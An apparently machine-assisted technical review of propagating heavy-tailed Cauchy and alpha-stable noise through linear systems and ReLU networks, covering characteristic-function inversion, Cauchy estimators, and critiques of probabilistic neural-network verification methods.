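An approximate distribution can be very inaccurate in the tail. For σ = γ = 1, Hansen and Tong find that the closest Student's t distribution by Kullback–Leibler divergence has 1.22 degrees of freedom. Its tail index is therefore 1.22 instead of 1, and it understates the probability of a value beyond ±1,000 by a factor of about 2.7.

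### A linear safety check

Consider a network with no ReLU, Y = 2X₁ − X₂, and call a non-negative output safe. The inputs are the ones in Pilipovsky and colleagues' example, independent Cauchy variables with centres 1 and −1 and scale 1. The CF of Y is

φ₁(2t)·φ₂(−t) = exp(2it − 2|t|)·exp(it − |t|) = exp(3it − 3|t|)

Y is therefore Cauchy with centre 3 and scale 3, and its distribution function gives

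P(Y < 0) = 1/2 + arctan(−3/3)/π = 25%

The inversion formula gives the same exact answer without using moments or recognising the distribution. At x = 0 its integrand is exp(−3t)sin(3t)/t, which integrates to arctan(1) = π/4, so the formula gives 1/2 − (1/π)(π/4) = 1/4.

The network clearly fails a 95% requirement. To pass, the output's centre would have to be at least 6.3 times its scale, so each input's scale could be at most 0.16. With Gaussian inputs that have the same centres, the network could pass with a distance from the median to a quartile of up to 0.55 for each input.

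A safe set with several flat faces requires one inversion per face. The sum of the faces' failure probabilities is an upper bound on the total failure probability, but this bound may be loose if the same inputs violate several faces.

Most CFs must be inverted numerically, which takes more computation when the tail is heavy. A common method replaces the integral with a sum over t = h/2, 3h/2, 5h/2, .... Apart from the error caused by stopping the sum, F(x) is then wrong by at most the larger of P(X < x − 2π/h) and P(X > x + 2π/h). A step of h = 0.8 guarantees that this error is below one in a million at x = 3 for a standard Gaussian, but a standard Cauchy needs a step of about 0.00002. The actual error is smaller for symmetric noise because the errors from the two tails mostly cancel, but this does not happen when the output has only one heavy tail.

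### Fitting the noise to data

So far the noise distribution has been known. In practice, an engineer has n readings and can compute the *empirical* CF,

φ̂(t) = (1/n) Σ exp(itXⱼ)

Its real and imaginary parts are averages of numbers between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to both:

P(|φ̂(t) − φ(t)| ≥ c) ≤ 4 exp(−nc²/4)

With 10,000 independent readings and one value of t chosen in advance, φ̂(t) is within 0.042 of the true value with probability at least 95%, whatever the noise distribution. Covering 100 such values at once increases the margin only to 0.060. No margin this small can cover every t, because the empirical CF is computed from finitely many readings and so keeps returning close to 1 as t grows, while the CF of Cauchy noise decays to zero.

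Inverting φ̂ directly would gain nothing, since it simply returns the share of readings below x. The CF becomes useful once the engineer assumes a form for the noise, such as symmetric alpha-stable. Taking logarithms twice then gives a straight line,

ln(−ln|φ(t)|) = α ln|t| + α ln γ

whose slope is the tail index. The centre has no effect, because it changes only the angle of φ(t) and not its magnitude. *On alpha stable distribution of wind driven water surface wave slope* (2008) fits such a line by regression to the slopes of water waves in a laboratory. *Parameter estimation for stable distributions with application to commodity futures log returns* (2017) also describes a shortcut that uses only two values of t. For a standard Cauchy variable, −ln|φ| is 0.5 at t = 0.5 and 1 at t = 1. Doubling t doubles it, so α = 1.

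Skewed noise has a fourth parameter, which engineers estimate from the angle of φ̂(t). *A nonlinear population Monte Carlo scheme for the Bayesian estimation of parameters* (2015) points out that this parameter loses its meaning and becomes hard to estimate as α approaches 2.

Fractional and logarithmic moments offer two other routes to α, provided the noise is symmetric about a known centre, taken here as zero. Fractional moments satisfy

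E|X|ᵖ · E|X|⁻ᵖ = 2 tan(πp/2) / (α sin(πp/α))

for p below both α and 1. The scale cancels, which leaves an equation for α. The logarithmic version is simpler:

Var(ln|X|) = (π²/6)(1/α² + 1/2)

The table compares the approximate standard errors for 1,000 standard Cauchy readings.

| Method | Standard error of α |
|---|---|
| CF at t = 0.5 and t = 1 | 0.08 |
| Fractional moments, p = 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Fractional moments, p = 0.45 | 0.09 |
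| Logarithmic moments | 0.05 |

Fractional moments are awkward for estimating α because the average of |X|ᵖ has a finite variance only if p is below α/2, so choosing p requires some knowledge of α. Logarithms avoid this, since ln|X| has finite moments of every order for every α. However, ln|X| is minus infinity at zero, and a digital sensor that rounds its readings will sometimes report exactly zero. The characteristic function method has neither problem. Its values of t only have to suit the scale of the noise, which the interquartile range estimates well enough.

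These small errors matter a great deal far from the centre. The probability of a value beyond ±c is roughly proportional to (γ/c)^α, so the effect of an error in α grows with the threshold c. With 1,000 Cauchy readings, the CF method gives a 95% interval for α of about 0.84 to 1.16. If the network fails when the noise exceeds 1,000γ, the failure probability is 0.21% at the lower end of the interval and 0.019% at the upper end, a factor of eleven. At a threshold of 1,000,000γ, the factor is about 100. Ten times as many readings would narrow the interval to about ±0.05 and reduce the factor at 1,000γ to about two.

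Errors in α matter even more near α = 2. The probability of a value beyond ±10γ is about 0.13% at α = 1.9 and about 10⁻¹² at α = 2, so an engineer who treats noise with α = 1.9 as Gaussian underestimates this probability by about nine orders of magnitude.

All of these intervals assume that the noise is alpha-stable. In principle, the behaviour of φ̂ near t = 0 would reveal the true tail, but the value at t depends mainly on readings of size 1/t or more, and few readings are that large when t is small. Among 1,000 standard Cauchy readings, only about six are beyond ±100, and the estimate of −ln|φ| at t = 0.01 is typically off by about 30%. Fits therefore use larger t, where φ̂ depends mainly on ordinary readings, and extrapolate to the tail. A safety guarantee that uses a fitted α depends on that extrapolation, even if its later steps are exact.

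### The Cauchy estimator

Control engineers have propagated Cauchy noise through linear systems for years. They estimate a changing state, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. The standard tool, the Kalman filter, is optimal for Gaussian noise and tracks only a mean and covariance. In *Cauchy Estimation for Linear Scalar Systems*, Idan and Speyer (2008) replaced the Gaussian noise with Cauchy noise in both the measurements and the system's motion.

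The first measurement brings a surprise. Suppose the state is initially Cauchy with centre x̄ and scale s, and the measurement is z = x + v, where v is Cauchy noise with centre 0 and scale γ. The density of x given z is proportional to the product of two Cauchy densities. It falls like 1/x⁴, fast enough for a finite mean and variance:

- mean: x̄ + (z − x̄)·s/(s + γ)
- variance: sγ(1 + (z − x̄)²/(s + γ)²)

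The formula for the mean resembles the Kalman filter's, with scales in place of variances. But the variance here grows when the measurement is far from what the engineer expected, whereas the Kalman filter's variance does not depend on the measurement.

Even a finite mean and variance can be a poor summary. With s = γ = 1, x̄ = 0 and z = 10, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 5.1. The density has two peaks, near 0 and 10, because either the state or the measurement noise must have been extreme and a single measurement is not enough to tell which. At the mean, the density is only about one-seventh as high as at either peak, so a controller that acted on the mean would be acting on an unlikely state.

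Each time step adds Cauchy noise, so the predicted state again has no mean until the next measurement arrives. Idan and Speyer write the density as a sum of simple fractions and update their coefficients. Each measurement adds one fraction, so the amount of computation grows slowly. In their simulations, the estimator did much better than a Kalman filter under Cauchy noise and only slightly worse under Gaussian noise.

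For several state variables, *Multivariate Cauchy estimator with scalar measurement and process noises* (Idan and Speyer, 2014) propagates the CF instead. The time step is easy because it uses only the rule for linear layers and the product rule. The measurement step is harder because multiplying two densities corresponds to an integral over their CFs. Idan and Speyer solve that integral exactly and get a sum of terms, each a coefficient times an exponential like the Cauchy CF. The one-variable Cauchy CF has a corner at t = 0, while this sum has a crease along each of several planes through the origin.

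The number of terms then grows rapidly. A term with m creases becomes m + 1 terms at each measurement, and each time step adds at least one crease to every term. A system with three state variables and one source of process noise starts with one term and three creases. If no creases coincide, it has 4 terms after the first measurement, 20 after the second, and about 6.7 million after the eighth.

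Snyder, Idan and Speyer (2021), in *Distributed Computation of a Robust Estimator Based on Cauchy Noises*, found a way to merge terms that have identical exponentials. Each coefficient is constant within the regions between the creases, so a fixed list of numbers can represent it, and the coefficients of matching terms can be added. In a three-variable example, this removed about 99% of the terms by the eighth measurement. The table gives the computing time on a single graphics card.

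| Measurements used | Time per estimate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.015 s |
| 7 | 0.053 s |
| 8 | 0.352 s |

The last measurement alone multiplies the time by more than six, so merging delays the growth but does not stop it. Snyder and colleagues therefore propose using only the latest few measurements. Fernández, Speyer and Idan (2015) had already applied this approach to two variables in *Stochastic Estimation for Two-State Linear Dynamic Systems With Additive Cauchy Noises*.

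In Snyder and colleagues' simulation, the estimator followed a sudden jump in the state and then ignored a spike in the measurement noise. The Kalman filter largely missed the jump in two of the three variables and reacted sharply to the spike. Under Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter performed better.

The most recent version, *Efficient Construction of the Characteristic Function of the Cauchy Estimator* (2025), also covers nonlinear systems and tests the method on target tracking. In the lecture *Robust Estimation of Dynamic Systems with Additive Heavy-Tailed Uncertainties*, Speyer compares the nonlinear extension to the extended Kalman filter, which replaces each nonlinear function with a linear approximation around the current estimate. Linearizing makes the method inexact, and the approximation is likely to be worst when the noise is largest. *Cauchy Drag Estimation For Low Earth Orbiters*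 uses the one-variable estimator only to correct the air density around a satellite, which solar storms can change abruptly, and uses an extended Kalman filter for the rest.

Hansen and Tong avoid this growth by assuming that only the measurement noise has a Cauchy part. They approximate the uncertainty about the state by a Gaussian at each step, so the prediction error always has a Voigt distribution and the filter stays the same size. If the signal and the noise both have scale 1, the estimated signal rises to a peak of 0.75 when the reading is about 2.5, then falls back towards zero as the reading increases. The filter treats an enormous reading as pure noise because a Gaussian signal is very unlikely to have produced it, but this means a real jump in the state also looks like noise.

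Snyder and colleagues use Cauchy noise because its tails are heavier than those of realistic noise, without claiming that real noise is Cauchy. They only hypothesize that this makes the estimator robust to unknown noise. Their evidence is simulated tracking errors, whereas a chance constraint would need a bound on the failure probability. The mathematics carries over only partly to neural networks. Linear layers are as easy to handle as the estimator's time steps, but the ReLU between them changes the shape of the distribution and needs a separate rule.

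## Passing a characteristic function through a ReLU network

Verifying a ReLU network with characteristic functions (CFs) also requires a way to compute the CF of a ReLU's output. In *Characteristic function of the positive part of a random variable*, Pinelis (2013) gives an exact formula for the CF of max(0, X) that works for any random variable, with or without moments. Pilipovsky and colleagues built their verifier on that formula. It is correct for a single neuron, but the verifier then multiplies the CFs of different neurons as if they were independent. Neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, so the final probability is an estimate with an unknown error and not a guarantee.

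### The formula for one ReLU

Pinelis starts from an identity that holds for every real x and t:

2 exp(it·max(0, x)) = 1 + exp(itx) + sgn(x)exp(itx) − sgn(x)

Here sgn(x) is 1 for positive x, −1 for negative x and 0 at zero. If x is positive, the 1 cancels the last term and leaves 2 exp(itx). If x is negative, the two exponentials cancel and leave 2, which is correct because max(0, x) is zero.

Averaging both sides over X turns exp(itX) into the CF φ(t). The remaining terms need the average of sgn(X)exp(itX), which comes from the *Hilbert transform* of φ:

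(Hφ)(t) = (1/π) ∫ φ(s)/(t − s) ds

The integral runs over the whole line except for a small symmetric gap around s = t, which then shrinks to zero. To see what it does, suppose X can take only one value x, so that φ(s) = exp(isx). Substituting u = t − s gives

exp(itx) · (1/π) ∫ exp(−iux)/u du

The cosine part of exp(−iux)/u is odd and cancels, while the sine part integrates to −iπ·sgn(x). The transform therefore multiplies exp(itx) by −i·sgn(x). Averaging over all values of X gives E[sgn(X)exp(itX)] = i(Hφ)(t), and the identity becomes

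φ₊(t) = ½[1 + φ(t)] + (i/2)[(Hφ)(t) − (Hφ)(0)]

where φ₊ is the CF of max(0, X). The averaging step is legitimate even for Cauchy noise, because the integral over u stays below a fixed limit however large x is. *Positive-part moments via the characteristic functions, and more general expressions* (2016) obtains the same result from a broader theorem and writes the two transforms as a single integral.

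For a standard Cauchy input, φ(t) = exp(−|t|) and (Hφ)(0) = 0 by symmetry. The real part of φ₊ is ½(1 + exp(−|t|)), and the imaginary part is

(1/π) ∫ sin(tx)/(1 + x²) dx

with x running from 0 to ∞. At t = 1 this gives φ₊ ≈ 0.684 + 0.206i. For small positive t the imaginary part is close to (t/π)ln(1/t), whose slope at zero is infinite. That agrees with the infinite mean of max(0, X).

### The algorithm

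The verifier works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Choose N frequencies between −T and T, and evaluate the CF of each input there.
2. For a neuron with weights wⱼ and bias b, compute the CF of its weighted sum z as φ_z(t) = exp(itb) · Π φⱼ(wⱼt), where φⱼ is the CF of its j-th input.
3. Apply Pinelis's formula to φ_z, replacing each Hilbert transform by a sum of 2M + 1 terms with spacing h.
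4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, then apply step 2 alone to the last layer.
5. If the safe set is c·y ≤ d, combine the outputs as in step 2 to get the CF of c·y, and invert it to find the probability that c·y is at most d.
6. Pass the network if this probability is at least 1 − p.

For a layer with m inputs and n neurons, step 2 takes about mnN multiplications and step 3 about 2nMN. In the Cauchy test, with N = 10,000 and M = 5,000, the hidden layer needed about 200,000 multiplications for the weights and a billion terms for the ReLUs, so the Hilbert transform accounts for nearly all the computation. According to *Solution of Wiener-Hopf and Fredholm integral equations* (2021), the fast Fourier transform can evaluate the same kind of sum in time proportional to N log N, compared with MN for direct summation.

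### Two experiments

The Cauchy test used 1,000 networks with the two inputs and ten hidden neurons described earlier, and with weights and biases drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Pilipovsky and colleagues ran 10,000 random inputs through each network and took the share of safe outputs as the truth. An earlier preprint by Pilipovsky and colleagues lists the average error in the safety probability for eight settings:

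| Spacing h | Frequencies N | M | Average error (percentage points) | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.6 | 17.8 s |
| 0.6 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.4 | 17.5 s |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.1 | 18.7 s |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.3 | 18.6 s |
| 0.7 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 7.3 s |
| 0.7 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 3.6 s |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.29 s |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.1 | 0.03 s |

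These errors are large relative to the 5% failure probability that the 95% requirement allows. An error of 2.1 points is about 40% of that allowance, and an error of 10 points is twice as large as the allowance. At the best setting, a typical error is enough for a network that fails 6% of the time to pass.

The method is still useful when a network is far from the threshold. For the network that Pilipovsky and colleagues plot, it estimated a safety probability of 23.6%, while sampling gave 27.9%. Both figures are far below 95%, so the verdict was right. The method also estimated the level that the output exceeds with probability 95%. Its estimate was −22.7 and the true value was −17.4, an error much smaller than that of a rival method based on a few hundred samples. The tail probability shrinks roughly like 1/c, so the true probability of an output below −22.7 is about 3.8%, compared with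 the 5% that the method computed.

Plain sampling did better on this test. With 10,000 samples, its standard error is at most half a percentage point, and running them through a ten-neuron network takes about 300,000 multiplications. An analytic method would be worth the extra computation if it could estimate very small failure probabilities, since rare failures seldom appear in a sample, but a method that is typically off by two percentage points cannot distinguish a failure probability of 0.1% from one of 1%.

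The other test used Gaussian inputs and a deeper network, with two inputs, five hidden layers of 50 neurons and two outputs. It took 15.3 seconds. This was slightly less than the Cauchy test took at the same N and M, although the network has 25 times as many ReLUs, presumably because the program processes the neurons of a layer in parallel. In plots of the first three neurons in each layer, the computed distribution functions are close to the sampled ones, except at zero. Pilipovsky and colleagues give no error figure for the output.

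### The point mass at zero

A ReLU turns every negative value into exactly zero. If X is continuous, max(0, X) therefore has a *point mass*: the single value 0 has probability P(X ≤ 0), and the distribution function jumps there by that amount. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, separate it out by rewriting Pinelis's formula as

φ₊(t) = P(X ≤ 0) + ½[φ(t) + i(Hφ)(t)]

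The first term is a constant, so φ₊ levels off at P(X ≤ 0) for large t instead of decaying to zero. For a standard Cauchy input at t = 50, the cutoff in the Cauchy test, φ is about 10⁻²² but φ₊ is still 0.5. Pilipovsky and colleagues' rule for choosing the cutoff assumes that CFs fall to zero, which is true for the inputs but not for a neuron's output after the ReLU.

This causes a problem when the program inverts the CF, because the inversion formula returns the midpoint at a jump in the distribution function. Suppose the one-neuron network max(0, X) has a standard Cauchy input, and its output counts as safe if it is at most 0. The output is safe with probability 50%, but the inversion formula gives 25%.

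Cutting off the integral at T also produces ripples near the jump, known as the Gibbs phenomenon. The computed distribution function overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height at a distance of π/T from the jump. For a neuron that is off half the time, this is 4.5 percentage points, almost the whole 5% allowance. A larger T moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't shrink it. Phelan (2017) found in work on option pricing that the Gibbs phenomenon affects how fast this type of Hilbert transform converges, and improved the results with filters that fade the function out gradually.

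Pilipovsky and colleagues attribute the inaccuracies in their Gaussian test to these jumps, and say the errors carry from layer to layer. The problem should be smaller with wide layers, because the CF at a neuron in the next layer is the product of the CFs of all the neurons before it. If 50 of those neurons each output zero half the time, the product levels off at 2⁻⁵⁰, which is negligible. A program could also remove most of the problem by subtracting the constant P(X ≤ 0), inverting the remainder, and adding the point mass back.

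Heavy tails create a separate numerical problem. The published paper claims "known error accuracy" because error bounds exist for this way of computing Hilbert transforms. Under the strongest bounds, the error shrinks exponentially as the spacing h decreases. But *Inverse Transform Method for Simulating Levy Processes and Discrete Asian Options Pricing* (Chen, Feng and Lin, 2011) states that the inversion step requires an MGF that is finite on an interval around zero and a CF that is integrable. The point mass violates the integrability condition. Cauchy noise violates the MGF condition, so the verifier still runs but loses its strongest error bound.

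### Neurons that share inputs

Step 2 multiplies the CFs of a neuron's inputs, which is correct in the first layer if the network's inputs are independent. From the second layer on, a neuron's inputs are the previous layer's neurons, which usually depend on the same noise. In the Cauchy test, two random numbers determine all ten hidden neurons. Pilipovsky and colleagues state the product rule without requiring the variables to be independent, and apply it at every layer. They give the correct joint CF for a linear layer, but say that in practice they propagate each component separately.

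A network with one input shows how much this can matter. Let x be standard Cauchy, and let the network compute

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

When x is positive, the first neuron outputs x and the other outputs 0, so the network outputs x. When x is negative, the network outputs 0 − (−x), which is also x. The output therefore always equals the input, and it exceeds 1 with probability exactly 25%.

The product rule treats the neurons as independent variables A and B, each of which is zero with probability 1/2 and otherwise has the Cauchy density ψ on the positive side. The difference A − B can exceed 1 in two ways, depending on whether B is zero:

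P(A − B > 1) = P(B = 0)·P(A > 1) + ∫ ψ(b)·P(A > 1 + b) db

with b running from 0 to ∞. The first term is 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125 and the integral is about 0.071, which makes 19.6%. The rule also gives the output a point mass of 1/4 at zero, the probability that two independent neurons are both off. The real output has no point mass at all, because exactly one of the two neurons is always on.

If outputs above 1 are unsafe and the designer accepts a failure probability of up to 20%, the verifier passes this network even though the network fails 25% of the time. The method is therefore unsound, even with exact arithmetic.

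No way of combining the separate CFs can fix this, because they don't contain the missing information. Since x is symmetric, ReLU(−x) has the same distribution as ReLU(x). The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which always outputs zero, therefore has the same two neuron CFs as the original network. The verifier returns 19.6% for both, but the true probability is 25% for the original network and 0% for the one that outputs zero.

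The error can also make a safe network look dangerous. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) clips its input to the range from 0 to 1, so its output never exceeds 1. The product rule, which treats the two neurons as independent, gives a probability of 7/32, or 21.9%, that the output exceeds 1. Saturation is one of the best protections against huge inputs, and it requires neurons to cancel, which independent neurons would not do reliably.

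The errors in the Cauchy test look like the result of such a mistake. With spacing h, the sum that replaces the Hilbert transform handles a value z correctly only if |z| is below π/h, and treats larger values as smaller ones. For a standard Cauchy variable, roughly the distribution of a typical neuron's weighted sum in this test, about 20% of values exceed this limit at h = 1.0 and about 2% at h = 0.1. Yet the average error fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points between those spacings. Sampling error in the reference accounts for less than half a point. An error from wrongly assuming independence would remain however fine the spacing. The number of frequencies may also be partly responsible, since it was 10,000 in all four runs and had a large effect elsewhere in the table.

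Both tests probably make the method look better than it is, because they use random weights. When a neuron adds up correlated inputs, each pair contributes to the variance of the sum in proportion to the product of its two weights. With random signs, these contributions average to zero over many networks. There is no reason to expect this of trained networks, particularly those that have learned to compare two readings or to saturate.

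The preprint says that the method propagates the distribution "without any loss of accuracy" and gives rigorous guarantees for any ReLU network and any input distribution. The published version drops the accuracy claim and claims only "statistical guarantees". Neither version adds the missing condition to the product rule, but Wang and Tsiotras (2025), one of whom co-wrote the paper, state it in *BaB-prob*. They write that the method assumes independence between the neurons in each layer and is computationally impractical for deep and wide networks. Their verifier uses branch and bound instead of CFs.

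### The cost of a joint characteristic function

The correct approach is to propagate the joint CF of all the neurons in a layer. When every neuron depends on a single variable, this is easy. Writing X₊ for max(0, X) and X₋ for max(0, −X), Pinelis shows that

E[exp(i(sX₊ + uX₋))] = ½[φ(s) + φ(−u)] + (i/2)[(Hφ)(s) − (Hφ)(−u)]

For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), s = t and u = −t. The Hilbert transforms cancel and leave φ(t), the CF of the input, which is correct because this network outputs x. Pinelis also gives a formula for a variable clipped to an interval, which covers the saturating network.

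With several inputs, the same identity works on one neuron at a time. Let φ(t₁, t₂) be the joint CF of two weighted sums before their ReLUs. Applying the ReLU to the first of them gives

½[φ(0, t₂) + φ(t₁, t₂)] + (i/2)[(H₁φ)(t₁, t₂) − (H₁φ)(0, t₂)]

where H₁ is the Hilbert transform in t₁ with t₂ held fixed. Repeating the step in t₂ completes the layer. This is exact, and it still needs no moments.

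The obstacle is the size of the grid. A joint CF of n neurons is a function of n frequencies, so a grid with N points in each direction has Nⁿ values. With N = 10,000, as in the Cauchy test, storing them takes about 1.6 gigabytes for two neurons and 16 terabytes for three. Ten neurons would need 10⁴⁰ values, or 10²⁰ if N were reduced to 100. Financial engineers have run into the same limit. Chen (2013) remarks in *Topics on Option Valuation and Model Calibration* that transform methods are usually practical only for problems with few dimensions.

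### Later attempts to handle dependence

Thompson and colleagues avoid the problem by changing what is random. In their setting the input is fixed and the weights are uncertain, as in a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights to express how little the training data determine them. Each neuron in the uncertain layer has its own random weights, independent of the others', so the product rule is exact for that layer. If a neuron's weighted sum is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, its CF after the ReLU even has a closed form:

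φ₊(t) = ½ erfc(m/(√2 s)) + ½ φ(t) erfc(−(m + is²t)/(√2 s))

where erfc is the complementary error function. No numerical Hilbert transform is necessary, and the first term is the point mass.

Their results suggest that the approach can work well when independence holds. On French motor insurance data, they computed the probability that a high-risk driver makes a claim above €80,000. Moment matching and sampling with 1,000 draws both underestimated the CF result by a factor of about 10⁸. With 10¹¹ draws, sampling converged to the CF result.

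The method does not carry over to Cauchy inputs, because a random input shared by several neurons would make the neurons dependent again, as would a second uncertain layer. Thompson and colleagues say the greatest limitation of their approach is that it cannot capture correlations between neurons. They suggest that future work track a simplified form of the covariance, but that would again require finite variance. Their training procedure already uses moments. For common models, it evaluates either derivatives of the CF at zero, which give the moments, or the CF at imaginary arguments, which gives the MGF. The closed-form training formulas would therefore fail if the weights were Cauchy.

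Another option is to keep the joint CF but simplify the network. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) expresses the output's CF through the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its slopes at a nominal input. This replaces the network with a linear function, for which the joint CF is easy to compute and includes all the dependence. As with the extended Kalman filter, the approximation is poor when the noise is large. Suppose the input of the saturating network above has centre 0.5 and scale 1. The slope at 0.5 is 1, so the linear version returns its input unchanged and exceeds 1 with probability 35%, although the real network's output never exceeds 1.

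In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) aim for sound bounds instead of using CFs. They describe each neuron by a list of intervals, with lower and upper limits on the probability of each. They describe the dependence between neurons with a *copula*, a function that links the quantiles of several variables regardless of their individual distributions. Their copula is imprecise, meaning that they track lower and upper limits on it too. Their rules for linear layers and activation functions never exclude a possible distribution, so the final bounds on the safety probability are valid even if the user knows the noise and its dependence only roughly.

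This construction doesn't require finite moments, so it is a natural candidate for Cauchy noise. However, the outermost intervals would have to be infinite. When a neuron subtracts one input in such an interval from another, the result could take any value, and the probability of that combination widens the gap between the bounds.

The ReLU's point mass causes difficulties here too, because Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues cannot tell exactly how much probability collapses to zero. They therefore merge all the intervals that might contribute, which loosens the bounds. The greater obstacle is again computation, which grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. A neuron that adds ten inputs, each described by 20 intervals, produces 20¹⁰ intervals, or about ten trillion, before any merging. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method, and expect that keeping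 it tractable may require further merging between layers.

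## Tracking only location and scale, and what happens in the far tail

A layer's joint characteristic function (CF) is usually too large to store. It takes much less memory to treat each output as Cauchy and store only its centre and scale. This gives a fast estimate that is often good near the centre but can miss nearly all the probability of a very large output. A short formula gives that probability from the network's slopes far from the centre.

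### Stable distribution propagation

Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, use three rules to pass Gaussian or Cauchy noise through a network. For Cauchy noise with centres x₀ and scales γ, they are:

- **Linear layer.** Wx + b turns x₀ into Wx₀ + b and γ into |W|γ, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.
- **ReLU.** If a neuron's centre is zero or positive, its centre and scale stay the same. If the centre is negative, both become zero, so the output is a constant.
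- **Other activation functions.** A function g turns x₀ into g(x₀) and γ into |g′(x₀)|γ.

The linear rule gives the exact distribution of each output if the inputs are independent. The other two rules replace the activation function with its tangent at the centre. The centre therefore passes through the network exactly as an ordinary input would, and the method works on a trained network without changes. Moment matching shifts the mean at every ReLU, so its central prediction drifts from the network's own output.

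Applying the rules one layer at a time treats neurons as independent, which they usually are not. With Cauchy noise, this can only overestimate the final scale, because absolute weights never cancel, but with Gaussian noise it can greatly underestimate the scale. In Petersen and colleagues' test with four ReLU layers and an input standard deviation of 0.1, the layer-by-layer version gave output standard deviations that were only 1% to 2% of the true ones.

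The better version uses the Jacobian of the whole network at the centre, with entries ∂fₖ/∂xⱼ. Output k then has centre fₖ(x₀) and scale

sₖ = Σⱼ |∂fₖ/∂xⱼ| γⱼ

The Jacobian sums all paths from an input to an output before absolute values are taken, so it accounts for cancellation between them. Computing it takes about as many network runs as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer, so a controller with one output needs roughly one extra run. If outputs up to c are safe, the estimated safety probability is 1/2 + arctan((c − f(x₀))/s)/π.

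The paper's supplement extends the linear rule to other alpha-stable noise, but its formula is wrong. For non-negative weights wⱼ, it gives the output scale as (Σ wⱼγⱼ^α)^(1/α), while the standard formula also raises the weights to the power α. The two formulas match for Cauchy noise, but at α = 2 the supplement's formula contradicts the paper's own Gaussian rule, which squares the weights. Petersen and colleagues also say that using absolute weights in their formula gives an upper bound for networks with negative weights, but this bound fails for large weights. With one input of scale 1, a weight of 2 and α = 1.5, the formula gives 1.59, but the true scale is 2.

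### The best approximation can still be poor

Petersen and colleagues prove that when a Gaussian variable passes through one ReLU, no Gaussian is closer to the true output in *total variation distance* than the one their ReLU rule gives. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The result counts a constant as a Gaussian with scale zero. The rule is optimal in the same sense for Cauchy input and Cauchy approximations.

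The proof uses only the point mass at zero. Let p₀ = P(X < 0), so the ReLU's output equals zero with probability p₀.

1. Any approximation with a positive scale has a density, so it gives the single value 0 no probability. Its distance from the truth is at least p₀.
2. Leaving X unchanged achieves exactly p₀, because the true output has the same density as X above zero.
3. The constant 0 has distance 1 − p₀, and any other constant has distance 1.

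If the centre is positive, p₀ is below 1/2 and leaving X unchanged is best. If the centre is negative, the constant 0 is best. Since p₀ depends on the median, not the mean, the argument doesn't use moments.

But the smallest possible distance may still be large. For centre 3 and scale 1, it is 0.13% for Gaussian input and 10.2% for Cauchy input. Reducing it to 0.1% requires a centre 3.1 standard deviations above zero for Gaussian input and 318 scale units above zero for Cauchy input.

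The rule's error depends on the sign of the centre. When the centre is positive, the rule spreads p₀ over negative values that a ReLU cannot produce, but its probabilities for outputs above zero are exact. When the centre is negative, the rule removes the upper tail altogether. Suppose the centre is −3, the scale is 1 and outputs above 10 are unsafe. The rule gives a failure probability of zero, while the true value is 2.4%. For Gaussian noise the true value is about 10⁻³⁸, so removing the tail causes negligible error.

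The theorem covers a single ReLU, but it is possible to bound the error for a whole network. The linear approximation is exact as long as the input stays in the same linear region as the centre. As Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) write out in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, that region is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden neuron. If neuron k has centre mₖ and scale sₖ before its ReLU, both from the Jacobian, then

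P(X leaves the region) ≤ Σₖ [1/2 − arctan(|mₖ|/sₖ)/π]

Subtracting this sum from the estimated safety probability gives a sound lower bound for independent Cauchy inputs, but the bound is rarely useful. For 100 hidden neurons to contribute no more than 5% in total, a typical neuron's centre must be about 640 scales from zero, compared with 3.3 standard deviations for Gaussian noise.

### Accuracy tests with Gaussian inputs

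Petersen and colleagues tested accuracy on small networks that classify iris flowers from four measurements. They added Gaussian noise to the inputs and used a million samples as the ground truth. The score is one minus the total variation distance, so 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over ten networks, each with four ReLU layers. DVIA is a computationally intensive kind of moment matching that tracks covariances.

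| Input standard deviation | Petersen and colleagues | DVIA | Layer-by-layer moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

The advantage over DVIA depends on depth. With only one ReLU layer and a standard deviation of 10, DVIA scored 0.90 and the linear method 0.86. The linear method also overestimated the spread when the noise was large. At a standard deviation of 1,000, its output standard deviations were 2.6 to 2.9 times the true ones, while DVIA's were too small by a similar factor.

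A larger test used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 500 colour photographs. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the predicted class probabilities differed from the sampled ones by an average of 0.07 percentage points. With standard deviation 0.1, the average difference was 3.7 points, which would use up most of a 5% failure allowance. The error also varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

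Petersen and colleagues tested the Cauchy version of their method on *selective prediction*, in which a classifier may decline to answer, but none of these accuracy tests used Cauchy noise. They gave 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 handwritten letters to a network trained only on digits. The network should decline the letters. They then ranked its answers by confidence and averaged the error rate over all possible cut-offs. A perfect ranking would score 12.5%. The usual measure of confidence scored 21.4%, the Gaussian version of their method 20.4% and the Cauchy version 19.2%.

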